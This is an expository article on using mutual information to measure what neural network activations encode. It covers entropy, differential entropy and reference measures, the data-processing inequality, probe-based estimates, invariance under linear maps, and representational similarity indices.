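# Continuous mutual information as a measure of what neural activations encode

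## What does it mean for activations to carry information?

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained neural networks, use it to measure how many bits of information a network's activations, or internal signals, encode about an input image or the grammar of a sentence, for example. The theory is simplest for discrete symbols, such as letters. Activations are vectors of real numbers, and extending the theory to them involves choices that aren't apparent from the final number of bits.

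A neural network is a sequence of simpler functions called layers. In the simplest kind of network, each layer multiplies a vector of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to every coordinate and outputs the new vector. The activation, T, is the vector that a chosen layer produces for one input, X, and researchers usually call a single coordinate of T a neuron. Defining probabilities for X and T requires an input distribution, which might give every image in a test set equal probability or match how often sentences occur on the web. In most networks, X fully determines T, so T is random only because X is. A concept, C, is a labelled property of the input, such as the language of a text or the part of speech of one of its words.

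Mutual information is defined over a whole collection of inputs and activations, with their probabilities, so a single activation vector on its own has no mutual information with anything. The same network can have a different value on a different collection.

### Counting bits

Claude Shannon founded information theory with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). His measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a variable X that takes separate values x with probabilities p(x),

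H(X) = Σ p(x) log (1/p(x)).

Entropy is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. It is zero when one value is certain. With n possible values, it is largest, at log n, when all are equally likely. The smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify X lies between H(X) and H(X) + 1, with H in bits. For example, if four outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits. Asking about the most likely outcome first, then the next most likely, takes exactly 1.75 questions on average.

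Conditional entropy, H(X|T), is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows T. One computes the entropy of X separately for each value of T and averages the results, weighting each value by its probability. Mutual information is the drop:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T).

The mutual information between X and T is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and T are independent. It is also symmetric, so knowing X reduces uncertainty about T by as much as knowing T reduces uncertainty about X.

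Suppose a toy network receives one of four words, all equally likely, and a single neuron responds as follows.

| Input | Activation | Is it an animal? | Does it begin with "c"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| dog | 0.2 | yes | no |
| car | 0.9 | no | yes |
| bus | 0.9 | no | no |

The input is equally likely to be a cat, dog, car or bus, so its entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An activation of 0.2 narrows the input to cat or dog, and 0.9 narrows it to car or bus. Either way, two equally likely options remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the activation carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the input. This result depends only on the two activation values being different, so 0.2 and 0.2001 would give the same answer.

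How much information a neuron carries depends partly on the input distribution. If cat and dog each appear 45 per cent of the time, and car and bus 5 per cent each, the same neuron with the same weights carries only about 0.47 bits, because its reading is now mostly predictable.

Because H(X|T) is an average over the values of T, a neuron can carry information about X even if some of its readings leave an observer less certain about X. Suppose three quarters of a collection of texts are in English, and a neuron is on for half of the texts, all of them English. Half of the remaining texts are English. Uncertainty about whether a text is English starts at 0.81 bits, falls to zero when the neuron is on, and rises to one bit when it is off. The neuron is on half the time, so the average is 0.5 bits, and the neuron carries about 0.31 bits of information on the language.

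### From symbols to real numbers

The subtraction H(X) − H(X|T) breaks down when both variables are continuous. A real number has infinitely many digits, so its Shannon entropy is normally infinite, and infinity minus infinity has no value. (A replacement called differential entropy exists, with drawbacks of its own.) The usual way round is to define mutual information by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution, P, departs from another, Q:

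D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x)),

with an integral over densities in place of the sum when x is continuous. In words: draw samples from P, ask how many times more probable P makes each one than Q does, and average the logarithm of that ratio. The result is also the average number of extra bits someone pays for encoding data from P with a code designed for Q. The divergence is zero only when the distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. Let P be a coin that always lands heads and Q a fair coin. Then D(P‖Q) is 1 bit, whereas D(Q‖P) is infinite, since a fair coin sometimes lands tails and P rules tails out altogether.

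Mutual information is the divergence between two ways of pairing inputs with activations. The joint distribution, p(x,t), describes the pairs as they really occur. The product of the marginals, p(x)p(t), describes what would occur if someone kept the same inputs and the same activations but shuffled them, so that each activation sat beside an input chosen at random. Then

I(X;T) = D( p(x,t) ‖ p(x)p(t) ).

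If the shuffling changes nothing, X and T are independent and the divergence is zero. For discrete variables with finite entropy, this formula agrees with the earlier one. In the toy network, four pairs occur before shuffling, each with probability 1/4. After shuffling, each of these pairs has probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The ratio is 2 for every pair, so the divergence is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, the same value the earlier formula gives.

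This definition doesn't use entropy, so it also applies to real-valued vectors. For two variables with a joint Gaussian distribution and correlation ρ, the integral equals ½ log (1/(1 − ρ²)). A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.21 bits, 0.9 gives 1.20 bits and 0.99 gives 2.83 bits, and the value grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. In the last instalment of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon approached the continuous case from the discrete one. He divided the continuum into many small regions, treated them as symbols in his calculations, and let them shrink. This works for mutual information because, as the regions get finer, the calculated values rise towards the value given by the divergence.

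A concept C usually has a short list of possible values, so its entropy H(C) is finite even when the activation T is a vector of real numbers. The mutual information I(C;T) = H(C) − H(C|T) therefore still makes sense, and it can never exceed H(C). For example, an activation can carry at most 1 bit about a yes-or-no concept, however large the network is.

Researchers chose mutual information over simpler measures for several reasons. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, note that it has meaningful units and that smooth invertible transformations of the variables leave it unchanged. Because of this invariance, researchers don't have to assume that individual neurons are the right axes for reading a layer. Mutual information also detects dependence of any shape. Suppose a neuron takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and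 a concept is present exactly when the neuron is at 0. The correlation between neuron and concept is zero, and no single threshold on the neuron separates the two cases, but the mutual information is 0.92 bits, the full entropy of the concept. Goldfeld and colleagues also note that mutual information is often impossible to calculate analytically and difficult to estimate from samples.

### Processing cannot add information

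The network computes T from X and has no other access to C. The data-processing inequality states the consequence:

I(C;T) ≤ I(C;X).

The proof is short. There are two ways to split up what X and T jointly reveal about C, depending on which of them an observer learns first:

I(C;X) + I(C;T|X) = I(C;T) + I(C;X|T).

I(C;T|X) is the information that the activation T adds about the concept C for someone who already knows the input X. It is zero because T depends on C only through X. So I(C;T) equals I(C;X) minus I(C;X|T). Since I(C;X|T) cannot be negative, I(C;T) is at most I(C;X). The two are equal when X adds no information about C for someone who already knows T.

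When each layer of a network depends on the input only through the layer before it, the inequality applies at every step, so information about the input, or about any concept, can stay level or fall with depth but cannot rise. The pixels of a picture already carry all the information about whether it shows a dog, and the last layer can at best match them, even though we ordinarily think of the network as working out what is in the picture as it goes along. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. These vectors cannot contain more information about the sentence's syntax than the sentence does. Training therefore does not improve the amount of information in this sense. It more likely improves the form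 in which the information is available, which mutual information does not measure.

Language models keep one vector for each word or word fragment, and researchers often study the vector at a single position. The inequality holds for the full set of vectors in a layer, but it may fail for a single position, because a deeper vector is a function of the earlier vectors at many positions. For example, "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love cheese". An early vector that depends on the word alone is identical in both sentences. Later layers mix in information from neighbouring words, so a deeper vector at the same position may well carry more information about the part of speech.

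### Two quantities and their estimates

A phrase like "the layer carries three bits" could refer to information about the input, I(X;T), or about a concept, I(C;T). By the data-processing inequality, I(C;T) can never exceed I(X;T), but it can be much smaller, even zero. In the toy network, I(X;T) is 1 bit, and the neuron carries 1 bit about whether the word names an animal but none about whether it begins with "c". A large I(X;T) means that activations distinguish many inputs, but it doesn't determine which distinctions they preserve. An engineer who wants a layer to discard irrelevant detail hopes for a low I(X;T) and a high I(C;T).

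Published numbers are usually estimates of these quantities. Both quantities depend on the true joint distribution, which is unknown, so researchers apply an estimator, a procedure for computing an approximate value, to a finite sample of inputs and their activations. Estimation error can account for an entire reported effect. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby in 2017, and Saxe and colleagues in 2018, plotted how information about the input changed over training. They computed it by binning, which replaces each neuron's output with the interval it falls in. Goldfeld and colleagues point out that in deterministic networks with strictly monotone nonlinearities, such as tanh, the true I(X;T) is either infinite or a constant that does not depend on the weights. They therefore attribute the changes in the plotted curves to estimation error rather than changes in mutual information, though they also argue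 that the binned estimate tracks a real geometric property of the activations.

Estimates of I(C;T) usually come from a probe, a separate model trained to predict the concept from activations. Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as an attempt to estimate I(C;T), and their derivation shows how such an estimate can miss. Let p(c|t) be the true probability of concept value c given activation t, and q(c|t) the probability that the probe assigns. The probe's cross-entropy, its average loss −log q(c|t) on fresh data, obeys

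cross-entropy = H(C|T) + average over t of D( p(·|t) ‖ q(·|t) ).

The last term is the probe's error and is never negative. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(C) therefore gives a lower bound on I(C;T), which falls short of the true value by the size of that error. In practice the bound is approximate, because H(C) is estimated from label counts and the cross-entropy from a finite test set.

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy of English part-of-speech tags, H(C), at 3.61 bits over 16 tags. They trained 50 probes on BERT's vectors and kept the one that did best on validation data. Its cross-entropy on the test set was 0.23 bits. Subtracting this from H(C) gives a mutual information estimate of 3.38 bits, or about 94 per cent of the entropy.

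The estimates in the same experiment cannot all be close to the true values. As a control, the team probed fastText vectors, which are fixed for each word regardless of the sentence. On the mild assumption that BERT never produces the same vector for two different words in context, one could in principle recover the word from BERT's vector and look up its fastText vector. By the data-processing inequality, BERT's vectors must then carry at least as much information about the tag as fastText vectors do. But the estimated information was lower for BERT in six of the eleven languages tested. The gap was widest in Turkish, where the remaining uncertainty about the tag was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the required functions from a finite training set, which for Turkish held 37,769 words.

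## Against what reference is continuous information measured?

Differential entropy is the finite part of a real-valued activation's Shannon entropy left after discarding a term that grows without limit. Its value depends on the activation's units and, more generally, on a reference that is implicit in the formula.

### What remains as the bins shrink

Suppose a single neuron's activation T has a smooth probability density p(t), and divide the real line into bins of width Δ. If the bins are narrow, the bin at t has probability of about p(t)Δ. The entropy of the bin label is then

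H(binned T) ≈ −Σ p(t)Δ log (p(t)Δ) = −Σ p(t)Δ log p(t) − log Δ,

where the last step uses the fact that the bin probabilities add up to one. As Δ shrinks, the remaining sum approaches the differential entropy,

h(T) = −∫ p(t) log p(t) dt,

while −log Δ grows without limit. So the binned entropy plus log Δ converges to h(T). Each halving of the bin width adds about one bit to the binned entropy, whatever the density, because it takes one more question to find out which half of the old bin contains the activation. For a vector with n coordinates, the diverging term is −n log Δ, as the article *Differential entropy* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics states. Halving the bins for a layer of 1,000 neurons therefore adds about 1,000 bits.

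A uniform variable on an interval of length a has differential entropy h = log a, which is zero when a = 1 and negative when a < 1, so a differential entropy of zero doesn't mean certainty. One way to interpret a value of h bits is that the variable is as uncertain as a uniform variable on an interval of length 2^h.

For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the integral is ½ log (2πeσ²). If a neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 1, recording it in units ten times larger makes every number ten times smaller.

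| | Original units | Units ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.1 |
| Differential entropy | 2.05 bits | −1.27 bits |
| Width of the same physical bin | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Binned entropy | 8.69 bits | 8.69 bits |

The binned entropy stays the same because the bins change along with the units. Differential entropy drops by log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, although the neuron distinguishes the same inputs as before. The network itself can also be rescaled without changing the function it computes, by dividing a neuron's output by ten and multiplying the weights applied to it by ten.

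Shannon remarked that in the continuous case "the measurement is relative to the coordinate system" (quoted in Ellerman, 2020, *Extending Shannon entropy to continuous variables*). Wolpert (2006) adds in the lecture notes *Statistical Inference* that differential entropy need not be finite and depends on an arbitrary choice of the measure used to define densities.

### Jaynes's reference measure

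Using bins of equal width is a choice. If one records the cube of an activation instead, bins that were equal become unequal. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed making the choice explicit. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he argued that Shannon's integral was not the correct measure for continuous distributions, and that one should take the limit of a discrete distribution whose points need not be evenly spaced.

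Place N points along the line, crowded in some places and sparse in others, so that the share of points near t follows a density m(t). Neighbouring points near t are then about 1/(N m(t)) apart, and the point at t has probability of about p(t)/(N m(t)). Putting these probabilities into Shannon's formula gives log N plus

H_m(T) = −∫ p(t) log (p(t)/m(t)) dt.

The term log N diverges as the number of points grows, and Jaynes's entropy is what remains when that term is removed. Information theorists call this construction the limiting density of discrete points, and m is the reference measure. Setting m(t) = 1 everywhere recovers differential entropy, so differential entropy also has a reference measure, which is uniform in whatever units are used for t.

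A change of units, or any other smooth invertible change of variable, no longer matters as long as one applies it to the reference too. Stretching the axis tenfold near t divides both p and m by ten there, so their ratio stays the same.

If m integrates to one, it is a probability distribution, and the formula is minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

H_m(T) = −D(p‖m).

Entropy measured relative to a reference distribution is never positive, and it is zero only when the activations follow the reference exactly. For example, a Gaussian activation with standard deviation 0.1 has an entropy of −2.61 bits relative to a Gaussian reference with the same mean and standard deviation 1. In units ten times larger, the standard deviations become 0.01 and 0.1, but the entropy is still −2.61 bits.

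Jaynes recognised that this does not determine m. In his work on prior probabilities in statistics, he interpreted m as the distribution that describes complete ignorance of the variable. To find it, he looked for transformations that turn a problem into an equivalent one. For instance, if a change of scale makes no difference to what someone knows about a positive scale parameter σ, the reference must be proportional to 1/σ. Applying this method to activations would require knowing which transformations of a layer produce an equivalent layer, and the theory of entropy doesn't specify them.

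### What different references would measure

A uniform reference over a range of length r gives D(p‖m) = log r − h(T). This measures how much more concentrated the activations are than values drawn uniformly from the range. A tanh neuron has a natural range, from −1 to 1, but many neurons have no upper limit, so the analyst has to choose a range. Doubling it adds one bit per neuron to the divergence, even though the network hasn't changed.

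If the reference is a Gaussian, the divergence depends on whether it is fitted to the data. When the Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the activations, the divergence equals the Gaussian's differential entropy minus that of the activations. This measures only how far the shape of the distribution is from Gaussian, so every Gaussian neuron scores zero, however widely its activations vary, and a uniformly distributed one scores 0.25 bits. The divergence of the activations from a fixed Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 also depends on their mean and variance.

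The reference could be the activations of an untrained network with the same architecture and inputs but random initial weights. The divergence would then measure how far training has moved the distribution of activations, which is probably closest to what an interpretability researcher would want from a reference. However, the divergence can be much larger when training widens the distribution than when it narrows it by the same factor. Suppose a neuron is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before training. If training shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1, the divergence is 2.61 bits. If training raises it to 10, the divergence is 68 bits, because such large values are extremely rare under the reference. If the trained neuron regularly takes values that the untrained one never produces, the divergence is infinite. The result also depends on which random weights are used for the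 untrained network.

The entropies and divergences above depend only on the distribution of T, so they don't measure what the activations encode. Shuffling the activations among the inputs would leave these quantities unchanged but destroy any mutual information with the input or with a concept.

### Why the reference cancels in mutual information

For a concept C with a short list of values, one can write

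I(C;T) = h(T) − h(T|C),

where h(T|C) is the average differential entropy of the activations within each concept value. Now switch to a reference m. The entropy of all the activations changes by the average of log m(t) over all of them. The conditional entropy changes by the average of log m(t) within each concept value, weighted by how common that value is, which comes to the same number. The subtraction removes it.

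Suppose a concept is present in half of the inputs, and a neuron's activation is uniform between 0 and 1 when the concept is absent and uniform between 1 and 2 when it is present. Then h(T) is 1 bit, h(T|C) is 0 bits, and the mutual information is 1 bit. Multiplying the activations by ten raises the two entropies to 4.32 and 3.32 bits, but their difference is still 1 bit.

Both entropies have to use the same reference. Taking h(T) from the original recording and h(T|C) from the rescaled one would give 1 − 3.32 = −2.32 bits, but mutual information cannot be negative. A less obvious version of this mistake is to standardise the activations separately within each concept value before computing h(T|C).

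Both entropies must also be finite, a condition the Encyclopedia of Mathematics attaches to the general formula I(X;T) = h(X) + h(T) − h(X,T). This condition fails when X is the continuous input to a deterministic network, because X then fully determines the activation T, and the difference of entropies cannot be relied on to give I(X;T).

### The input distribution does not cancel

Mutual information needs no reference measure, but it depends on the input distribution, as it did in the toy network of four words. A noiseless on-off detector carries 1.0 bit about the input if it fires on 5 of 10 equally likely inputs, and 0.469 bits if it fires on 9 of 10.

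Mutual information is much smaller for rare concepts. A perfect detector of a concept present in 1 per cent of inputs carries only about 0.08 bits on average. When it fires, it provides 6.64 bits, because the concept had a probability of one in a hundred. But it fires on only one input in a hundred, and the other ninety-nine readings provide about 0.015 bits each. If a researcher builds a balanced dataset, with the concept in half of the examples, the same detector carries 1 bit, over twelve times as much. A low value can therefore mean that the neuron is a poor detector or that it is an excellent detector of something rare.

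Dividing by the entropy of the concept, H(C), helps with perfect detectors, which then score 100 per cent on either dataset. It doesn't solve the problem for imperfect ones, such as a detector that fires on 90 per cent of the inputs with the concept and 10 per cent of those without it.

| Inputs with the concept | H(C) | I(C;T) | Share of H(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 53 per cent |
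| 1 per cent | 0.081 bits | 0.025 bits | 31 per cent |

The detector is equally sensitive in both rows, but when the concept is rare, most of the detector's firings are false alarms, so a firing is a less reliable sign that the concept is present.

Communication engineers have a quantity that removes the dependence on how often each input occurs. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any input distribution can produce, with the relation between input and output held fixed:

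capacity = max over p(x) of I(X;T).

The same definition works for a concept if we vary how common the concept is and keep the distribution of activations for each concept value fixed. The perfect detector then has a capacity of 1 bit and the imperfect one 0.53 bits, however rare the concept is in a dataset.

Capacity measures what a neuron could carry if someone chose the inputs to suit it, whereas mutual information on a natural dataset measures what it carries in use. The distribution that achieves the maximum may consist largely of inputs that the network would rarely receive. For real-valued signals, capacity also again depends on a choice of scale. If Gaussian noise with variance N is added to a signal whose average square can be at most P, the capacity is ½ log (1 + P/N), or 3.33 bits when P is a hundred times N. Without a limit on the average square, the capacity is infinite.

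### Normalising by nearest-neighbour distances

A recent proposal takes the reference from the data. Truong and Giuliani (2026), in *An Invariant Measure for Differential Entropy*, published in the journal *Entropy*, start from the distance between each sample point and its nearest neighbour. They take the median of these distances, r, divide the data by it, and compute the differential entropy of the result:

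h(T/r) = h(T) − log r.

In Jaynes's terms, this is a flat reference with density 1/r. Multiplying a single variable by a constant multiplies r by the same factor, and shifting the variable does not change r, so neither affects the normalised entropy. In simulations with 10,000 samples each, Truong and Giuliani obtained 1.060 nats for uniform distributions, 1.150 for normal ones and 1.227 for exponential ones, whatever the scale.

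The printed definition of r needs a correction. The median distance between neighbours shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the sample size n grows, so h(T) − log r would rise by about one bit each time the sample doubled. The published values instead fit an r equal to n times the median distance. For a uniform variable between 0 and 1, h(T) is 0 and this product approaches 0.347, which gives −ln 0.347 = 1.06 nats, as in the paper's table.

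Truong and Giuliani prefer the median to the mean partly because the mean gave negative entropies for the normal and exponential distributions. The median gave positive entropies for all fourteen families they tried, and they leave open whether it always does. With the corrected scaling, the entropy can be negative even with the median. For example, if a neuron's activation is spread evenly over an interval of length 1 for 60 per cent of inputs, and confined to a separate interval of length 0.001 for the other 40 per cent, the normalised entropy is about −0.2 nats. This happens because the wide group largely determines the median distance, while the narrow group lowers h(T). A neuron that is nearly silent on many inputs could have a distribution like this.

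The normalisation can improve an estimate of mutual information, but it cannot change the true value, because the terms in log r cancel as they would for any other reference. Truong and Giuliani drew 10,000 samples of independent normal variables with standard deviations of 0.01 and 100, whose true mutual information is zero. A standard nearest-neighbour calculation returned −1.32, because the variable with the larger standard deviation dominated the distances between points. Their normalised version returned 0.01.

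The abstract claims invariance under affine transformations. For vectors, mathematicians normally use that term for any invertible linear map followed by a shift, including rotations and shears. The theorem that Truong and Giuliani prove for two variables covers only rescaling and shifting each variable separately, and the difference matters for activations. Take two independent Gaussian neurons, each with standard deviation 1, and normalise each by its own r:

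- Stretching the first neuron's axis by ten raises the joint differential entropy by 3.32 bits. It also raises the first neuron's log r by 3.32 bits, so the normalised entropy stays the same.
- Stretching by ten along the diagonal between the two axes also raises the joint differential entropy by 3.32 bits. But both neurons now have a standard deviation of 7.11, so their two values of log r rise by 5.66 bits in total, and the normalised entropy falls by 2.34 bits.

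The missing 2.34 bits are the mutual information that the diagonal stretch creates between the two neurons. The normalised entropy therefore depends on the axes used to describe the layer.

Truong and Giuliani also describe a version that treats a vector as one variable, with a single r based on distances in the full space. This version doesn't favour particular axes, but it is not exactly invariant under unequal stretching. In two dimensions, stretching one direction by a factor of four should double r. But if the samples are four points at the corners of a rectangle 2 units wide and 1 unit high, stretching the width to 8 units leaves r unchanged, because each point's nearest neighbour is still 1 unit away. The discrepancy shrinks when samples are so dense that the probability density hardly varies between neighbours, but no feasible sample is nearly that dense in a layer with thousands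 of neurons.

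## What happens to the measure when activations are linearly transformed?

Multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix shifts their differential entropy by a fixed amount but leaves their mutual information with any other variable unchanged. A change of units is the simplest case. Another is a rotation, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of several.

### Why the shift cancels

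Let A be a square matrix with an inverse, and let U = AT be the transformed activation. The matrix turns a small region of volume V around t into a region of volume |det A| × V around At, where det A is the determinant of A. The new region holds the same activations as the old one and so has the same probability, which means that the density must change by the inverse factor:

p_U(At) = p_T(t) / |det A|.

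Taking the negative logarithm of both sides and averaging over the activations gives

h(AT) = h(T) + log |det A|.

A rotation preserves volume, so it leaves the differential entropy alone.

The formula also holds within each concept value, so h(T|C) rises by the same amount and the shift cancels, as a change of reference does:

I(C;AT) = h(AT) − h(AT|C) = h(T) − h(T|C) = I(C;T).

This is the usual textbook argument, and *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) gives a version of it.

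A smooth invertible map f that isn't linear, such as applying tanh to every neuron, stretches some regions more than others. Near t, it scales volume by |det J(t)|, where J(t) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at t. Differential entropy changes by the average of log |det J(T)|. Mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio p(c,t)/(p(c)p(t)). The map divides both p(c,t) and p(t) by |det J(t)|, so the ratio stays the same at every point and mutual information doesn't change.

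The data-processing inequality also proves the result without densities. Since U is a function of T, I(C;U) ≤ I(C;T). Since f has an inverse, T is also a function of U, so I(C;T) ≤ I(C;U), and the two are equal. This argument works for the input X as well as for a concept, even where the entropies are infinite.

### Matrices without an inverse

A weight matrix that maps 1,000 neurons to 100 has no inverse, because it sends many different activations to the same output. The data-processing inequality implies that this mapping cannot increase mutual information. How much information is lost depends on which directions the matrix discards.

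Suppose a concept is present in half of the inputs. One neuron's activation, S, is uniform between 0 and 100 and carries no information about the concept. A second neuron outputs S when the concept is absent and S + 1 when it is present. Subtracting the first activation from the second gives 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, so the pair carries 1 bit about the concept. Projecting onto this difference keeps the full bit, but projecting onto the second neuron keeps only 0.01 bits, because only activations below 1 or above 100 reveal whether the concept is present.

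A linear map from 100 neurons to 1,000 usually loses no information. If the columns of its matrix are linearly independent, one can recover the original activation from the longer vector, so the mutual information stays the same. The nonlinear function that follows may still lose information. The common ReLU function, for example, replaces every negative value with zero, so unlike tanh it has no inverse.

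### Gaussian vectors and canonical correlations

If T and another vector Y are jointly Gaussian, their mutual information is

I(T;Y) = −½ Σ log (1 − r²),

where the sum runs over the canonical correlations r between the two vectors. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation that any weighted sum of T's coordinates can have with any weighted sum of Y's coordinates. The next is the highest that a new pair of weighted sums can reach when each is uncorrelated with the sums already chosen, and so on until the shorter vector has no dimensions left. To compute them, one takes the singular values of the matrix

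Σ_TT^(−1/2) Σ_TY Σ_YY^(−1/2),

where Σ_TT and Σ_YY are the covariance matrices of the two vectors and Σ_TY holds the covariances between them.

The formula follows from invariance. *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* (2024) states that for any jointly Gaussian pair with a non-singular covariance matrix, there are invertible maps, one for each vector, that simplify the relation between them. After the maps, every coordinate has variance 1, and each coordinate of T is correlated with at most one coordinate of Y. Uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent, so the coordinates split into independent pairs. Each pair contributes ½ log (1/(1 − r²)), the mutual information between two Gaussian variables with correlation r, and the contributions add up.

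For example, let Y be the brightness and contrast of an image, and suppose they are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation 1. Two neurons, T₁ and T₂, are also independent with standard deviation 1. T₁ has a correlation of 0.8 with brightness and T₂ has a correlation of 0.6 with contrast, and neither responds to the other property. The canonical correlations are 0.8 and 0.6, which contribute 0.74 and 0.32 bits, so the mutual information is 1.06 bits.

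Rotating the activations by 45 degrees produces two new neurons, (T₁ − T₂)/√2 and (T₁ + T₂)/√2. Both have a correlation of 0.57 with brightness, and their correlations with contrast are −0.42 and 0.42, so neither tracks brightness as well as T₁ did or contrast as well as T₂ did. But adding the new neurons and dividing by √2 gives T₁ back, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives T₂ back. The best weighted sums therefore still have correlations of 0.8 with brightness and 0.6 with contrast, and the mutual information is still 1.06 bits.

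The last row below shows what happens if one multiplies T₁ by ten before rotating. All values are in bits.

| Activations | Differential entropy | First neuron alone | Second neuron alone | Sum over neurons | Both neurons together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.09 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Rotated | 4.09 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Stretched, then rotated | 7.42 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 1.06 |

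The formula is exact only for jointly Gaussian vectors. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper that uses the same formula, warns that it can be biased even with unlimited data. The paper gives an example where the correlation is zero while the true mutual information grows without limit.

The canonical correlation formula also lacks mutual information's invariance to invertible nonlinear maps. *Beyond Normal* (2023), a benchmark of estimators, shows this with two independent Gaussian variables, the first of which has a correlation of 0.8 with a third variable. The benchmark twists the plane of the first two into a spiral by rotating each point through an angle proportional to its squared distance from the centre. The twist is invertible, so the true mutual information between the pair and the third variable stays at 0.74 bits.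 But at one radian per unit of squared distance, the canonical correlation drops to 0.16 and the formula gives 0.02 bits. With 10,000 samples, the other estimators in the benchmark also generally got worse as the twist increased, but the decline was most visible for the one based on canonical correlations.

### Whole layers and single neurons

Invariance is useful because the coordinates of a layer are partly arbitrary. If the next step in the network multiplies the activations by a weight matrix W, one can replace the activations T with AT and the weights W with WA⁻¹, and the network computes exactly the same function. A measure that changed under this replacement would depend on how someone had written the network down. Mutual information doesn't. (Estimates that use bins or added noise lose this property, because the bins and the noise have a fixed size.)

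The invariance holds for the whole vector but not for totals or averages over single neurons. Rescaling or reordering neurons leaves such totals unchanged, but mixing neurons changes them. In the table, the sum over neurons goes from 1.06 to 1.00 to 1.46 bits, while the pair carries 1.06 bits throughout. The last sum is too high because both neurons are now near copies of T₁, so it counts the information about brightness twice.

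The sum of the information in individual neurons can also be far lower than the information they carry together. In the example with the hidden difference, the sum is 0.01 bits, but the two neurons together carry 1 bit. Replacing the second neuron with the difference is an invertible linear map, and it raises the sum to 1 bit. A comparison of the average information per neuron in two layers therefore depends on using the neurons as axes, and it could reverse after a rotation that leaves the network's function intact.

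### The same information in a harder code

A measure that is unchanged by every invertible map gives the same value to a code that is easy to read and to a scrambled version of it. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga et al., 2019) illustrates this with image compression. A PNG file determines the original picture exactly, so its bits carry all the information in the pixels. But a linear classifier, which can only compare weighted sums of its inputs, would probably recognise objects less well from the file's bits than from the pixels.

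They then demonstrated the effect with trained networks. They split MNIST images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves of 392 pixels each, and passed each half through its own encoder, a network that turns it into a new vector. The encoders used the RealNVP architecture, which is invertible whatever its weights. Each of its 30 coupling layers leaves part of the vector unchanged and uses that part to compute a shift for the rest, so one can always recompute the shift and subtract it.

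Because the encoders are invertible, the mutual information between the two encoded halves of a digit always equals that between the halves themselves, and the information that the encoded top half carries about the digit's identity is constant. The mutual information between the halves is finite, since neither half determines the other.

Tschannen and colleagues trained the encoders to maximise an estimate of the mutual information between the encoded halves, and tried two estimators. Every setting of the weights already achieved the maximum mutual information, so training could not increase it, but the estimates still rose. A linear classifier that read the digit from the encoded top half also became more accurate, exceeding the roughly 85 per cent that a linear classifier achieves on the raw pixels.

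They next trained an encoder with the same architecture to make the linear classifier's task as hard as possible. The encoder began close to the identity map, so the classifier was at first about as accurate as it was on raw pixels. Its accuracy then fell well below that level, even though the encoded image still carried exactly as much information about the digit as the original.

In a further experiment, the encoders started out invertible but could become non-invertible. As the estimate and the accuracy rose, the encoders became harder to invert because they stretched some directions far more than others. True mutual information is already at its maximum when the encoder is invertible, so an increase in it can't explain the improvement. Tschannen and colleagues attribute the success of such training methods largely to the choice of encoder and estimator, which happen to favour codes that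 suit a linear classifier.

The invariance of mutual information is enough to guarantee that encoders with equal information can differ in accuracy. The experiments also show that ordinary training, within a single architecture, can produce such encoders with very different accuracies under a linear classifier. A simple nonlinear network reaches about 94 per cent accuracy on the raw top halves of the images, so the pixels contain a good deal of information about the digit that a linear classifier fails to use.

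The encoders also had to be nonlinear for this to work. An invertible linear map cannot change the accuracy of the best linear classifier, because multiplying the classifier's weights by the inverse matrix undoes the map.

### Should a measure ignore every linear map?

Researchers who compare layers, or networks trained from different random starting weights, want a similarity index, a number that is high when two sets of activations represent the same inputs in the same way. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) argues for an index based on canonical correlations, because it is invariant to invertible linear maps and shifts, and a layer's activations typically go through such a map before the network uses them. Researchers can also use the index to compare two networks whose neurons don't correspond one to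 one.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, accept that a network's function can stay the same when its activations undergo an invertible linear map, but they give two reasons why a similarity index should not ignore such maps. One is that an index that ignores them can fail to distinguish different activations when there are few inputs. With three inputs and two neurons, for example, the activations are the corners of a triangle in a plane. An invertible linear map followed by a shift can turn any triangle into any other, so an index that ignores both must give all triangles the same score.

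Their theorem generalises this to n inputs and p neurons, where p is at least n. Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers, with one row for each input. If the rows of each matrix are linearly independent, adding p − n suitable rows to each gives invertible square matrices X′ and Y′. Then A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible, and XA = Y. Any similarity index that is unchanged by invertible linear maps therefore gives X and Y the same similarity to every third layer, whatever the two layers represent.

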